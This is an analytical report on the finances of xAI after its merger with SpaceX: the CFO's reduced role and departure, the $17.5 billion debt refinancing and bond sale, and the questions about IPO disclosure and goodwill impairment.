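For his first four months, Armstrong ran the finances of a company with its own shareholders and about $17.5 billion of loans and bonds, not counting the chip leases. By 5 March, a month after the merger, xAI had no outside shareholders, and SpaceX had borrowed the money to pay off the $17.5 billion. Armstrong kept his title, but Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's CFO, then had authority over xAI's finances.

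### Reporting to Johnsen

The only direct evidence for Armstrong's new reporting line is one entry in The Information's organisation chart, the 27 February version of which shows Johnsen overseeing him. Peterson's *SpaceX* (2026), an earlier version of the chart dated 11 February, shows that Musk had only four direct reports at SpaceX, so it is unsurprising that a subsidiary's finance chief reported to someone else.

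*Meet the SpaceX insiders Elon Musk trusts* (Lazarus, 2026), a Fortune article that the crypto exchange MEXC republished in full, reports that Johnsen also took over xAI's financial operations in February. Lazarus gives no source for this and does not mention Armstrong. Lazarus also writes that Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, began helping to oversee xAI's operations after the merger, so other functions besides finance came under SpaceX's executives.

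It is less clear whom Armstrong reported to before the merger. Musk was xAI's chief executive, and a CFO normally reports to the chief executive. If Armstrong reported to Musk, the merger put Johnsen between them.

### Which powers moved to SpaceX?

A finance chief at an independent company has four main powers: raising equity, speaking to investors, setting budgets and borrowing.

The power to raise equity moved entirely to SpaceX, because the merger turned xAI's shares into SpaceX shares or cash and left xAI with no stock of its own to sell. Employees and other eligible holders took $2.9 billion in cash, according to SpaceX. In March, SpaceX replaced a share award that Musk held in xAI with one in SpaceX.

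The job of speaking to investors also moved to SpaceX. In January, Armstrong was one of the new leaders on xAI's investor call, but after the merger the investors who mattered were SpaceX's. SpaceX executives prepared for "testing-the-waters" meetings, private talks that US rules allow with large investors before an IPO, according to Octus' *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan* (2026). Johnsen became the main financial spokesman. In an interview with the investor Gavin Baker, he presented AI computing as one of the businesses that SpaceX's rockets make possible, Rogelberg reported. Estrada (2026), in *For SpaceX CFO Bret Johnsen, the challenge starts*, described Johnsen's next task as proving that SpaceX could keep its promises as a public company.

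The evidence that Armstrong lost power over budgets is weaker. SpaceX says that since the first quarter of 2026 Musk has divided resources among three segments: space, connectivity (mainly the Starlink satellite internet service) and AI. It also told investors that it could cut spending on data centres and move the money to another segment. xAI therefore had to compete with the rocket and satellite businesses for money. But Musk had also run xAI before the merger, and there is no sign that he ever let Armstrong decide how much it spent. Armstrong may have lost some influence over the budget, but he probably never controlled it.

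Most borrowing moved to SpaceX, though xAI's subsidiaries kept some of it. The $20 billion loan that SpaceX took out in March restricts how much its subsidiaries may borrow, but the xAI subsidiary that rents chips from Valor kept amending and signing leases in its own name after the merger. xAI also kept a small credit line secured on investments it owned, and the limit had risen from $150 million to $250 million by the end of March. A divisional finance chief could still handle this kind of work, but no source shows that Armstrong did.

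The merger also created a lot of accounting work. SpaceX finished restating three years of accounts on 30 March, eight weeks after the deal, and xAI's finance staff must have supplied many of the numbers. If Armstrong led that work, he spent much of his remaining time on accounting, the part of the job in which he had the least experience.

### The $17.5 billion of debt

About $12.5 billion of the debt came from Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter, which Armstrong had advised on. A group of banks led by Morgan Stanley held $13 billion of loans that they did not sell to other investors until early 2025, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* (2026). In 2025, X replaced nearly half of that debt, part of which could have cost as much as 13% a year, with a loan at a fixed rate of 9.5%.

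xAI borrowed the other $5 billion in June 2025, before Armstrong joined. It issued $3 billion of high-yield bonds, which come from risky borrowers and pay more interest to make up for the risk. It also took out $2 billion of loans for working capital and general purposes, according to Davis Polk's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility*, a note from the law firm that advised the lenders.

Some of the loans had floating rates tied to SOFR, a benchmark based on the cost of borrowing overnight against US government debt. The table uses the balances and terms in SpaceX's filing.

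| Debt | Owed at end of 2025, $ million | Yearly interest rate | Early-repayment penalty, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| X loan from 2022 | 6,504 | SOFR + 6.5% | 0 |
| X loan from 2025 | 5,966 | 9.5% | 425 |
| xAI fixed-rate and floating-rate loans | 1,990 | 12.5% on half, SOFR + 7.25% on half | 221 |
| xAI bonds | 3,000 | 12.5% | 518 |
| Total | 17,460 | | 1,163 |

(The penalties add up to $1,164 million because of rounding.)

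On 2 March Morgan Stanley was telling lenders, on behalf of X and xAI, that the companies would repay all of the debt, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026). The companies had not disclosed the source of the money. xAI had just raised $20 billion from investors, so a reasonable guess would have been that it was paying out of its own cash.

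SpaceX was borrowing the money. In April, Reuters reviewed an excerpt from SpaceX's confidential IPO filing, which showed that one new loan had replaced two loans at X and three borrowings at xAI (*Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing*, 2026).

### Why early repayment cost extra

xAI was to redeem its bonds at about $1.17 for every dollar borrowed, Bloomberg reported, according to The Standard's *Elon Musks X xAI plan to repay US175 billion in debt*. On $3 billion of bonds, a premium of 17 cents per dollar comes to $510 million. The penalty that SpaceX later disclosed was $518 million.

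Investors who buy a bond paying 12.5% expect to collect that interest for some time. If the company could repay them whenever it found a cheaper loan, they would lose their high return just as the company became safer. Bond contracts therefore usually make the borrower compensate investors for early repayment. These investors had expected at least two years of interest.

The terms of xAI's bonds help to explain the size of the premium. They set a penalty of 6.25%, or $188 million, for repayment before 15 July 2027. The interest due between the repayment on 5 March 2026 and that date added about $510 million, for a total of nearly $700 million. But the bondholders were getting their $3 billion back 16 months early and could invest it elsewhere. If they could earn about 4% a year on it, a fair price would be close to $1.17 per dollar of debt. The exact formula may have differed, but this result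 is close to the actual price.

The other penalties brought the total to $1.16 billion. SpaceX recorded a larger loss of $1.53 billion on the repayment. The $363 million difference matches the part of the old loans' arrangement costs that the companies had not yet counted as expenses, so it was probably not new cash spending.

### The bridge loan

SpaceX borrowed $20 billion from a group of banks led by Goldman Sachs that also included Morgan Stanley. This was a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower means to replace with longer-term funding. X Corp. and two xAI companies guaranteed it. SpaceX used $18.9 billion to pay off the old debts, including interest and penalties, which left about $1.1 billion for other purposes.

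The loan's effective interest rate was 4.58% on 31 March. SpaceX could repay it at any time without a penalty, but had to do so by September 2027, or by March 2028 if it paid for extensions. The loan was unsecured, whereas X's old lenders had a claim on nearly all of X's assets.

Banks charged SpaceX less because it was a much safer borrower. Its connectivity segment made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while the AI segment lost money. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) contrasted SpaceX's government contracts and growing satellite business with xAI's scant revenue. xAI could hardly have borrowed at 4.58% by itself, however well Armstrong negotiated with banks. The lower rate came at the expense of SpaceX's shareholders, whose company was now responsible for debts that Musk's other businesses had run up.

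SpaceX also had reason to act quickly because buying xAI had broken the terms of its unused $1.5 billion credit line, which limited how much debt its subsidiaries could have. This put SpaceX in technical default, meaning it had breached the agreement without missing a payment. Its banks waived the breach on 2 March, the day SpaceX completed the refinancing. SpaceX therefore needed to deal with xAI's debt regardless of its opinion of Armstrong.

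The refinancing did not lastingly reduce SpaceX's total debt, which was $29.1 billion at the end of March, including leases. Reuters reported a fall from $22.05 billion at the end of 2024 to $20.07 billion on 2 March. According to SpaceX's later accounts, the first figure is for the end of 2025 and includes $4.5 billion for the first chip lease. The second figure seems to exclude all the leases.

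### The $25 billion bond sale

On 23 June SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds. It told investors the proceeds would repay the bridge loan in full, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *SpaceX is raising its first-ever bond days after a record IPO*. The bonds mature between 2031 and 2056 and pay 5.35% to 6.65% interest.

The three main credit-rating agencies rated SpaceX's bonds investment grade, at BBB, BBB+ and Baa1, according to FI Desk's *SpaceX seeks bridge loan relief with mega bond issuance*. Those ratings opened the bonds to many investors who avoid high-yield debt. Orders peaked at $89 billion, even though SpaceX's shares had just lost about a quarter of their value in three trading sessions.

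The bonds cost more than the bridge loan, so SpaceX gave up some of its interest savings. In return, it no longer had to repay $20 billion by 2027 or 2028, and its interest rate could not rise with SOFR.

### How much interest did SpaceX save?

The saving depends on which debts are compared, because each new borrowing was larger than the last. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- Each debt stays in place for a full year, with the old loans at their balances at the end of 2025.
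- SOFR is 3.7%, which is consistent with the bridge loan's rate. A change of half a percentage point would alter the interest on the old debt by less than $40 million.
- Arrangement fees and early-repayment penalties are left out, except for any fees already in the bridge loan's effective rate.
- The bond interest uses the amounts and rates in Davis Polk's *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering*.

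| Debt | Amount, $ billion | Average rate | Yearly interest, $ billion | Yearly interest on $17.46 billion, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old X and xAI debt | 17.46 | 10.5% | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Bridge loan | 20.00 | 4.58% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Bonds | 25.00 | 5.86% | 1.46 | 1.02 |

The bridge loan halved the yearly interest bill, which would have saved about $920 million over a full year. This is consistent with The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk's debt costs* (2026), which put the new bill at around $900 million. But SpaceX replaced the loan after less than four months, so it never saved that much.

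With the bonds, SpaceX's interest bill is about $380 million a year lower than on the old debt, even though the company owes $7.5 billion more. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, gave similar figures of $1.8 billion before and $1.5 billion after. The last column of the table measures the benefit more fairly because it compares the cost of borrowing the same amount, and it shows a saving of about $820 million a year.

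At that rate, the savings would take about 17 months to cover the $1.16 billion of penalties. The refinancing was therefore worthwhile for a company that expected to keep the debt for years, but it worsened SpaceX's cash position at first.

### The share sale

SpaceX refinanced xAI's debt while preparing for its IPO. It confidentially filed a draft registration statement on 1 April (a report cited by Octus dated the filing to late March). The Information reported Armstrong's exit about a week later. SpaceX filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 20 May. Its cover lists Johnsen among the people to receive copies of official correspondence.

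SpaceX raised $75 billion in June by selling 555.6 million shares at $135 each (Wheatley, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX raises record-breaking $75B after pricing IPO*). *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (Axios, 2026) gave a higher total because the banks that ran the sale had an option to buy another 83.3 million shares, which would have brought in $11.25 billion more at the same price.

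Under the bridge loan's terms, SpaceX had to put the IPO money towards repaying the loan within six months. By selling bonds instead, it could keep the IPO money for other uses. That decision concerned the whole group's cash, and Armstrong had reportedly left more than two months earlier.

### What was Armstrong's part?

No known account credits Armstrong with a role in the merger or the refinancing. The Information reported that Johnsen was responsible for folding xAI into SpaceX and then taking the combined company public. Rogelberg also described Johnsen as busy with the merger before the IPO.

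Armstrong may not have been central to either deal, even though mergers were his speciality and much of the debt came from a purchase he had worked on. His former bank, Morgan Stanley, was speaking to the lenders, but it had arranged the old debt and would probably have had that role whoever was xAI's CFO. Goldman Sachs led the new loan. And because Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, there may have been little for a merger specialist to negotiate.

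He may still have helped prepare the repayment. Before a company repays a loan, it has to agree the exact amount with the lenders and make sure they release their claims on its assets. The borrower's finance chief commonly oversees this, and on 2 March Armstrong was still finance chief of both borrowers.

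## Why did he leave?

Nobody has published a reason for Armstrong's exit. According to Babu, the two people who told The Information about it placed it in a "broader wave" of senior departures, which describes the timing but doesn't explain why he left.

Four explanations are plausible. The merger with SpaceX may have left the combined company with two finance chiefs when it needed only one. Armstrong may have finished the deals that Musk wanted him for. He may have left as part of a general clear-out of xAI's managers, or he may have fallen out with colleagues. More than one of these could be true, and most leave open whether he resigned or SpaceX pushed him out. The merger fits the known facts best, because it shrank his job and SpaceX's CFO seems to have taken over what was left. There is hardly any evidence of a quarrel, although one could have stayed private.

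### Two finance chiefs

A merged company needs only one person to deal with its investors, lenders and auditors. If Armstrong left for this reason, we would expect him to have gone within months of the merger, Bret Johnsen to have taken over his work, and xAI not to have hired a successor.

The timing fits, since The Information reported his exit 66 days after SpaceX bought xAI. There is also some evidence that Johnsen took over Armstrong's work. A few weeks before SpaceX's June share sale, Bloomberg reviewed an xAI organisation chart that showed more than a dozen Musk allies running engineering, product and finance. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Raid*, a short summary of Bloomberg's report, Johnsen "now runs xAI's books". It is less clear whether xAI looked for a successor, because the company did not answer when CFO Dive asked.

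Armstrong's departure also had a precedent. Banki, X's finance chief, left about six months after xAI bought X, and he said the merger's progress was one reason his job was done.

The merger made it easy for SpaceX to do without Armstrong but did not force it to, because he and Johnsen were not really rivals for one post. According to The Information, Armstrong was working under Johnsen by 27 February, so SpaceX kept both men for at least several weeks. Large groups often give a big division its own finance chief, and the AI segment accounted for most of SpaceX's capital expenditure.

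Johnsen's new role is also weaker evidence than it looks. If Armstrong had quit without warning, Johnsen, as his boss, would have been the obvious stand-in, and the chart Bloomberg saw could have looked the same.

Armstrong may instead have quit because he disliked the smaller job. He had led global technology mergers at Morgan Stanley and might well not have wanted to stay on as a division's finance chief. In that case the merger would still have caused his departure, but he would have made the decision himself.

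### Was his work finished?

Shawn Cole, the recruiter at Cowen Partners, leaned towards this explanation. He told CFO Dive that Armstrong may always have been "more of a transitional hire than a long-term finance operator". He said that bankers are most useful while a company is raising money or structuring deals, and that companies nearing an IPO often move to a different kind of finance chief.

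Cole was an outsider speaking after Armstrong had left, when it is easy to assume that a short tenure was planned that way.

Armstrong left at about the point when a banker on a short assignment might be expected to leave. By early April, the share sale, the merger, the refinancing and the restated accounts were all finished, and SpaceX had just filed for its IPO.

On the other hand, two of the biggest deals, SpaceX's IPO and its June bond sale, were still to come. Armstrong no longer had much claim to the dealmaking left in Musk's companies, because nearly all of it now belonged to SpaceX and therefore to Johnsen. So this explanation is mostly the same as the one about the merger.

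Musk had also hired Armstrong to repair X's finances, a job that had little to do with deals. X's advertising revenue was falling again in Armstrong's last full quarter, so if Musk meant him to stay until X had recovered, he left early.

The date is also slight evidence against a planned exit, because Armstrong left about nine weeks before SpaceX's shares began trading. Someone choosing when to end his own assignment would normally have wanted to stay for the IPO, especially if some of his shares depended on his staying. But the terms of his share award are not public, so this evidence is weak.

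Planned exits at listed companies are usually easy to recognise. The newsletter in which Estrada discussed Liberatore's departure also listed that week's other CFO moves:

- The restaurant chain Sweetgreen named a successor to its finance chief, who was retiring and would stay for six months as an adviser.
- The household-goods company Spectrum Brands promoted an insider, kept the outgoing CFO until the end of the year, and stated in a filing that he was not leaving over a disagreement.

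Nothing like this accompanied Armstrong's exit. Unlike Banki, he did not post a farewell. This is only weak evidence against a planned transition, because listed companies have to announce such changes, while Musk's private companies rarely explain theirs. In April, outsiders had only two anonymous sources and no reply from the company, which could have followed either a quiet, scheduled departure or an angry one.

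### The clear-out at xAI

Armstrong left a company that was losing most of its leaders. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that six of xAI's 12 founders, a count that includes Musk, had left by 11 February. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, had both left that week. Also on 11 February, Musk told staff that he was reorganising xAI into four areas, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026): the Grok chatbot, coding, the Imagine video product and Macrohard.

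The remaining five co-founders left within about six weeks. Guodong Zhang, who oversaw image generation, announced his exit on 12 March, the day Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", Bloomberg reported. Four days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* that nine of the 11 co-founders other than Musk had left, along with about a dozen senior engineers. The last two were Manuel Kroiss, who led the team that does the first stage of model training, and Ross Nordeen, who left on 27 March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

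Some of these people chose to leave and others were forced out. Musk was unhappy with xAI's coding tools and brought in "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla, the Financial Times found. According to Reuters' *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (2026), they audited the company and dismissed several employees whose work they considered inadequate, and Musk pushed out more co-founders. Musk played down the exits as part of a planned reorganisation. He had told staff in February that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones.

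Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX senior vice-president in charge of Starlink, then became president of xAI. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* reported this on 8 April, one day before the news about Armstrong. Nicolls wrote in a memo to staff that xAI was "clearly behind" its competitors, and he named new leaders, several of them from SpaceX, for model training, product and infrastructure. By 7 May The Information described him as in charge of xAI.

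The timing of Armstrong's departure and the choice of his replacement would closely fit his removal as part of the clear-out. SpaceX people were taking over one xAI function after another, and Johnsen's move into xAI's finances looks like part of that. The takeovers continued after Armstrong left. In June, a Starlink engineer replaced Diego Pasini as head of the team of human experts who help train Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

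The public notes to The Information's 27 February chart highlighted four people at xAI: co-founders Zhang and Toby Pohlen, who had both just taken on bigger roles, along with Pasini and Armstrong. Within 15 weeks, three had left and the fourth had lost his post.

Nearly everything known about the clear-out concerns engineering. Musk complained about coding tools, and Nicolls complained in his memo that xAI was getting "embarrassingly low" training performance from its computers. No report mentions an audit of the finance team, and Business Insider's account of the April reorganisation names no one in finance. As far as is publicly known, Armstrong did not report to Nicolls. Musk's remark about early-stage people also fits Armstrong poorly, because he joined more than two years after xAI's launch, partly to sort out problems that others had left.

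The researchers also had a financial reason to leave that Armstrong lacked. Meta had reportedly offered top AI researchers packages worth up to $300 million over four years, according to The Next Web, but companies were not bidding for finance chiefs in the same way. The researchers' exits are therefore weak evidence about why Armstrong left.

Business Insider reported that xAI had recently dismissed several of its recruiters. These cuts are more relevant than those in engineering because SpaceX already handled its own recruiting, as it did its own finance. They might have been ordinary savings from the merger, but they might equally have been about performance, since Musk had apologised in March for xAI's turning away talented applicants.

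Nordeen left 13 days before the report about Armstrong. His appears to be the closest in time of the senior departures for which a name and date are known. Business Insider described him as formerly one of Musk's closest deputies. Armstrong also knew Musk well, but that evidently was not reliable protection that spring.

The clear-out and the merger may be impossible to separate, since SpaceX's managers were carrying out both. If Johnsen decided that he did not need a finance chief at xAI, the decision would have looked like both a merger saving and another exit in the clear-out.

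### Did he fall out with someone?

Liberatore's case gives some idea of how a quarrel at xAI can become public. Less than four weeks after news of his exit broke, the Financial Times named him among the executives who had clashed with Musk's inner circle.

Nothing similar about Armstrong has surfaced in eight months. This is some evidence that nothing similar happened, because reporters had good sources inside xAI during 2026. Business Insider saw Nicolls's memo, and Bloomberg saw an organisation chart and a later staff note. At least two people talked to The Information about Armstrong himself, apparently without describing a dispute.

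Armstrong's history with Musk also makes him less likely than Liberatore to have clashed with Musk's circle. A disagreement with Johnsen is easier to imagine, because Johnsen came from a different background and had only just become Armstrong's boss. This is guesswork, and no report describes how they got on.

A quarrel might not have leaked for several reasons. It could have involved only two or three people. SpaceX was about to sell shares, so lawyers were telling anyone who knew to be careful. Reporters were also busy covering the co-founders, and a loyal associate of Musk's would be unlikely to give them a story that embarrassed Musk.

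Armstrong might also have left without any argument, to avoid being blamed for something. Michael Morris, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada in 2025 that many executives leave because they "don't want to become the 'fall guy'" when new ventures run into regulators. A finance chief facing an IPO has a similar worry, but Armstrong's should have been milder than usual because Johnsen was the one who had to sign SpaceX's registration statement.

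### How unusual is a six-month stay?

Six months is a very short tenure for a finance chief, and at most companies it would suggest that something had gone wrong. It is weaker evidence of trouble at xAI if executives often leave Musk's companies anyway.

Morris told Estrada that turnover among Musk's direct reports at Tesla was 44%, compared with about 9% at Meta, Amazon and Netflix. He did not state the period, but such rates are normally annual. If these are, someone who reports to Musk has about a 25% chance of leaving in any six months, compared with about 5% at the other three companies.

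These rates cover senior executives in general. A survey of CFO tenure, or a study of finance chiefs after a takeover or before a share sale, would be a much better guide to Armstrong's case. The rates are even less applicable to him because by February he reported to Johnsen.

Finance chief turnover at xAI and X has recently been, if anything, worse than at Tesla. Liberatore lasted 102 days, Banki about 11 months and Armstrong about six. At a yearly departure rate of 44%, the chance of all three leaving within a year of starting would be about 9%. But three people are a tiny sample, and mergers probably account for at least one of the exits. Johnsen's 15 years at SpaceX show that a finance chief can last under Musk.

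A rough calculation shows what difference the setting makes. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a reader initially sees a 10% chance that a new finance chief will quarrel seriously with his colleagues, and that 60% of finance chiefs who do so leave within six months. The reader then learns that this finance chief did leave within six months.

| Setting | Chance of leaving within six months without a quarrel | Chance that there was a quarrel, given that he left |
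|---|---|---|
| Meta, Amazon or Netflix | 5% | 57% |
| Tesla, reporting to Musk | 25% | 21% |
| A Musk company just after a takeover | 50% (a guess) | 12% |

At an ordinary large technology company, so quick an exit would make a quarrel more likely than not. At xAI after the merger, it should barely change the reader's mind. (The 5% and 25% are a little too high, because they include people who did leave after quarrels, so the true chances of a quarrel in those two rows would be somewhat higher.)

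No dispute has been reported, which lowers the odds again. If reporters would have uncovered half of all such disputes within eight months, the 21% estimate falls to about 12%, and the 12% estimate falls to about 6%.

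## Did SpaceX have to tell investors?

SpaceX almost certainly did not have to tell investors about Armstrong's departure. It was still private when he left, and the US rule on announcing departures covers a listed company's own senior officers. It is less clear whether SpaceX had to disclose the wider turnover at xAI. A group that advises pension funds complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that SpaceX's share-sale filing omitted the co-founders' exits and did not discuss whether those exits had reduced the value of xAI's assets.

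### The rule on departures

A listed US company must report certain events on a Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Item 5.02 covers the departure of the chief executive, the president, the principal financial, accounting or operating officer, or anyone doing a similar job. It also covers "named executive officers", the few executives whose pay the company must publish.

SpaceX had no duty to file these forms in April. The duty begins when a company's public offering takes effect or its shares are listed, and for SpaceX both happened in June. xAI had no listed shares either. Tesla was the only publicly traded Musk company at the time, as Accounting Today's *SpaceX financials flagged as concern to SEC* noted. Tesla had agreed to put $2 billion into xAI, but it had to report only on its own officers.

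Even if SpaceX had been listed, Item 5.02 would probably not have covered Armstrong. It applies to officers of the company that files the form, and SpaceX's principal financial officer was Johnsen. xAI reportedly remained a separate legal company after the merger. According to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026), Musk and others consistently described a "reverse triangular merger", in which a shell company owned by the buyer merges into the target, which survives as a subsidiary. Item 5.02 covers a subsidiary's finance chief only if he is also one of the parent's named executives, or if the subsidiary has to file its own public reports.

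An 8-K would have given the date Armstrong left, but not the reason. When an officer leaves, Item 5.02 requires the company to disclose only the departure and its date. The company must describe a disagreement if a director resigns over one, but not if a finance chief does.

### Who counts as an executive officer?

The rules for the S-1 registration statement apply to private companies too. Item 401 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules, requires the company to list its executive officers and describe their recent careers. Rule 3b-7 defines an executive officer as the president, a vice-president in charge of a principal business unit or a function such as finance, or anyone else who makes policy for the company. Rule 405 repeats this definition for offering documents. A subsidiary's officers may count as executive officers of the parent if they make policy for it.

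There is a case for including xAI's finance chief. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI segment brought in only 17% of SpaceX's revenue but accounted for most of its capital expenditure. The other two segments together made an operating profit of $526 million, but the AI segment's losses left the group with an operating loss of $1.9 billion. Someone with real power over that segment's spending would have shaped the whole group's finances. But Armstrong reported to Johnsen, and there is no sign that Armstrong set policy for SpaceX.

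SpaceX listed three executive officers as of 1 May, and Michael Nicolls was not among them, although he was running both Starlink and xAI by then. If SpaceX did not count the head of xAI as an executive officer, it is very unlikely to have counted xAI's finance chief. But the list reflects SpaceX's own judgement, and companies have some reason to keep such lists short, because executive officers generally have to report their trades in the company's shares.

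By the time investors could read the S-1, Item 401 did not require SpaceX to disclose anything about Armstrong, because it covers only people who hold office or are about to take it. SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 30 March, two days before the date given in news reports, when Armstrong was probably still in his job. SpaceX submitted its second confidential draft on 7 May, four weeks after the report of his exit.

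Item 401 also has a provision on "significant employees", which applies mainly to companies going public. These are people, such as research scientists, who are not executives but contribute a great deal to the business. Some of xAI's co-founders might have qualified if they had stayed.

### Was the S-1 misleading without the exits?

Besides the required items, a company must disclose any other material facts needed to keep the document from misleading investors. Under a test the US Supreme Court set in 1976, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information.

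Armstrong's exit probably fails that test. News outlets had reported it two months before the offering, and Johnsen, who was responsible for SpaceX's figures, was still there. The answer would be different if Armstrong had left because he believed the accounts were wrong, but nobody has suggested that. Investors probably won't get a formal assessment of SpaceX's financial controls until early 2028, because a newly listed company normally gives its first one in its second annual report.

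The loss of all 11 of Musk's co-founders is harder to dismiss. SpaceX warned investors in general terms that the tight labour market had made recruiting harder, "particularly with respect to our AI segment", and that "continued turnover" might hurt morale as it expanded the AI business. By saying "continued", SpaceX acknowledged that people had already been leaving. It also listed retaining key personnel among the difficulties of absorbing an acquired business, and named xAI as a recent acquisition that might disappoint.

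Some of SpaceX's wording is weaker. It wrote that it "could experience" a loss of key personnel if it failed to integrate its acquisitions. By then, xAI had already lost every co-founder except Musk. Describing a risk as merely possible after it has happened can mislead investors, and the federal appeals court for the western states has let shareholders sue Alphabet and Facebook on that ground. SpaceX tried to protect itself by telling readers, at the start of its risk factors, not to infer from them whether a given risk had already occurred.

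On balance, SpaceX has a reasonable defence, because it acknowledged turnover and the press had reported the exits for months. Still, investors would have learned more from one sentence giving the number of co-founders who had left than from the general warnings.

A shareholder might not be able to test this in open court, because SpaceX's bylaws send certain shareholder claims to mandatory arbitration. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), in *Letter to SpaceX re*, had objected to that plan on 13 May. They represent public pension funds in New York and California with more than $1 trillion between them, and wrote that they knew of no major US company that had gone public with such a clause. Their letter was about Musk's control of the company and his conflicts of interest, and they did not raise staff departures at xAI or the value of its assets.

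### SOC's letters

The complaint about the co-founders came from SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owned no SpaceX shares. It had first written to the SEC on 6 May, two weeks before the S-1 became public. According to Accounting Today, it asked the regulator to check the accuracy of SpaceX's financial disclosures, the independence of its auditor, and the accounting for its dealings with xAI and Tesla. SOC was already worried about goodwill impairment, a write-down of the amount a company paid for a business above the value of the business's identifiable assets.

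In early June SOC warned potential buyers that SpaceX's valuation was inflated, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*. SOC's second letter to the SEC came on 16 June, four days after trading began and too late to help anyone who had bought in the offering.

Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes the June letter. SOC made two main points:

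- SpaceX's S-1 did not disclose that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, and it left out Musk's post about rebuilding the company.
- Those events might have called for an impairment test, a check on whether assets are still worth what the accounts say, but SpaceX did not discuss whether it had considered one.

The article does not mention Armstrong. The SEC declined to comment on a specific company, and SpaceX did not immediately respond. No later reply from either seems to be public.

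SOC's lack of shares does not affect whether it was right. Its first point is the question about risk warnings discussed above. Its second depends on which xAI assets were in SpaceX's accounts and at what value.

### What common control did to the accounts

When one company buys another from unrelated owners, it records what it bought at current value. If the price exceeds the value of everything it can identify, it records the difference as goodwill. Goodwill from an expensive purchase can be very large, and the buyer has to write it down if the business later proves to be worth less.

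Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so accountants treat the merger as a reorganisation within one group. Under the US rules for companies under common control, SpaceX took over xAI's assets and debts at their existing book values. The merger created no new goodwill, and the $250 billion price never appeared as an asset. Consistent with this, SpaceX's total assets at the end of March were $102 billion, including everything that belonged to xAI and X.

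Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company with $20 billion of net assets in its accounts is sold for $250 billion and is worth $150 billion a year later.

| $ billion | Bought from strangers | Under common control |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets recorded, including goodwill | 250 | 20 |
| Value a year later | 150 | 150 |
| Write-down | 100 | 0 |

The business has lost the same $100 billion of value in both cases. Under common control, the loss doesn't appear in the accounts because the high price was never recorded there.

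No outsider tested the price, and TaxProf Blog notes that no investment bank gave an opinion on its fairness. *The Common Control Troika*, a blog post by the consultancy Development Corporate, complains that this method let SpaceX bypass an arm's-length valuation, but the accounting did not cause that problem, and SpaceX did not get to choose the method. An unfair price would have harmed SpaceX's other shareholders by diluting their stakes, and an impairment test is not designed to detect that kind of harm.

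SpaceX may still carry some goodwill from Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. He bought the company from unrelated shareholders, so the deal would have gone through ordinary purchase accounting, and any goodwill left from it would have passed to xAI and then to SpaceX. The accounts also show a past write-down in this part of the business, a charge of nearly $3.8 billion in 2023 for the Twitter brand, which Musk dropped that year. The charge made up most of the AI segment's $4.0 billion operating loss for 2023.

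### Can staff exits trigger an impairment test?

Executive departures can help trigger an impairment test for goodwill. US companies test goodwill at least once a year, and sooner if events make it more likely than not that a business unit is worth less than its value in the accounts. The accounting standard includes changes in management or key personnel among its examples of such events. A company weighs them together with everything else it knows about the unit, so it was fair for SOC to ask about the co-founders' exits and Musk's remark about rebuilding.

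The test would compare the unit's current value with its value in the accounts, and xAI would have passed by a wide margin. Even if we unrealistically assume that all $102 billion of SpaceX's assets belonged to the AI business and that the business had no debts, its value would have had to fall by 59% from the merger price before SpaceX had to write anything down.

Musk set the merger price himself, but outside investors had valued xAI almost as highly a month earlier. The share sale in June valued all of SpaceX at more than $1.5 trillion. Buyers did not put a separate price on xAI, so they may have thought it was worth very little. But SpaceX had told them that expanding its AI computing was one of the main uses for their money.

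Data centres and chips have a different test, and it is harder to say whether they would pass. The company first needs a reason to doubt that it can recover their cost. It then adds up the cash it expects the assets to bring in over their remaining lives, without discounting later cash. The company writes the assets down to their current value only if that total is less than their value in the accounts.

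Departures are a weak reason to run this test, because chips remain useful after researchers resign. The accounting standard lists continuing losses as a reason, so SOC might have had a stronger argument if it had started from the AI segment's growing losses.

Much of what the co-founders took with them was never in the accounts, because companies cannot record a skilled workforce as a separate asset. Companies also generally record research spending as an expense when it occurs, so if Musk scrapped a model and started again, most of the money spent on it had already been expensed.

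SOC also criticised SpaceX's note on "subsequent events", which covers events after the accounts closed on 31 December 2025. The co-founders SOC had in mind left in February and March, so their exits would normally not change the year-end values, and any write-down would have belonged in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX had to mention the exits in the note only if leaving them out would make the accounts misleading.

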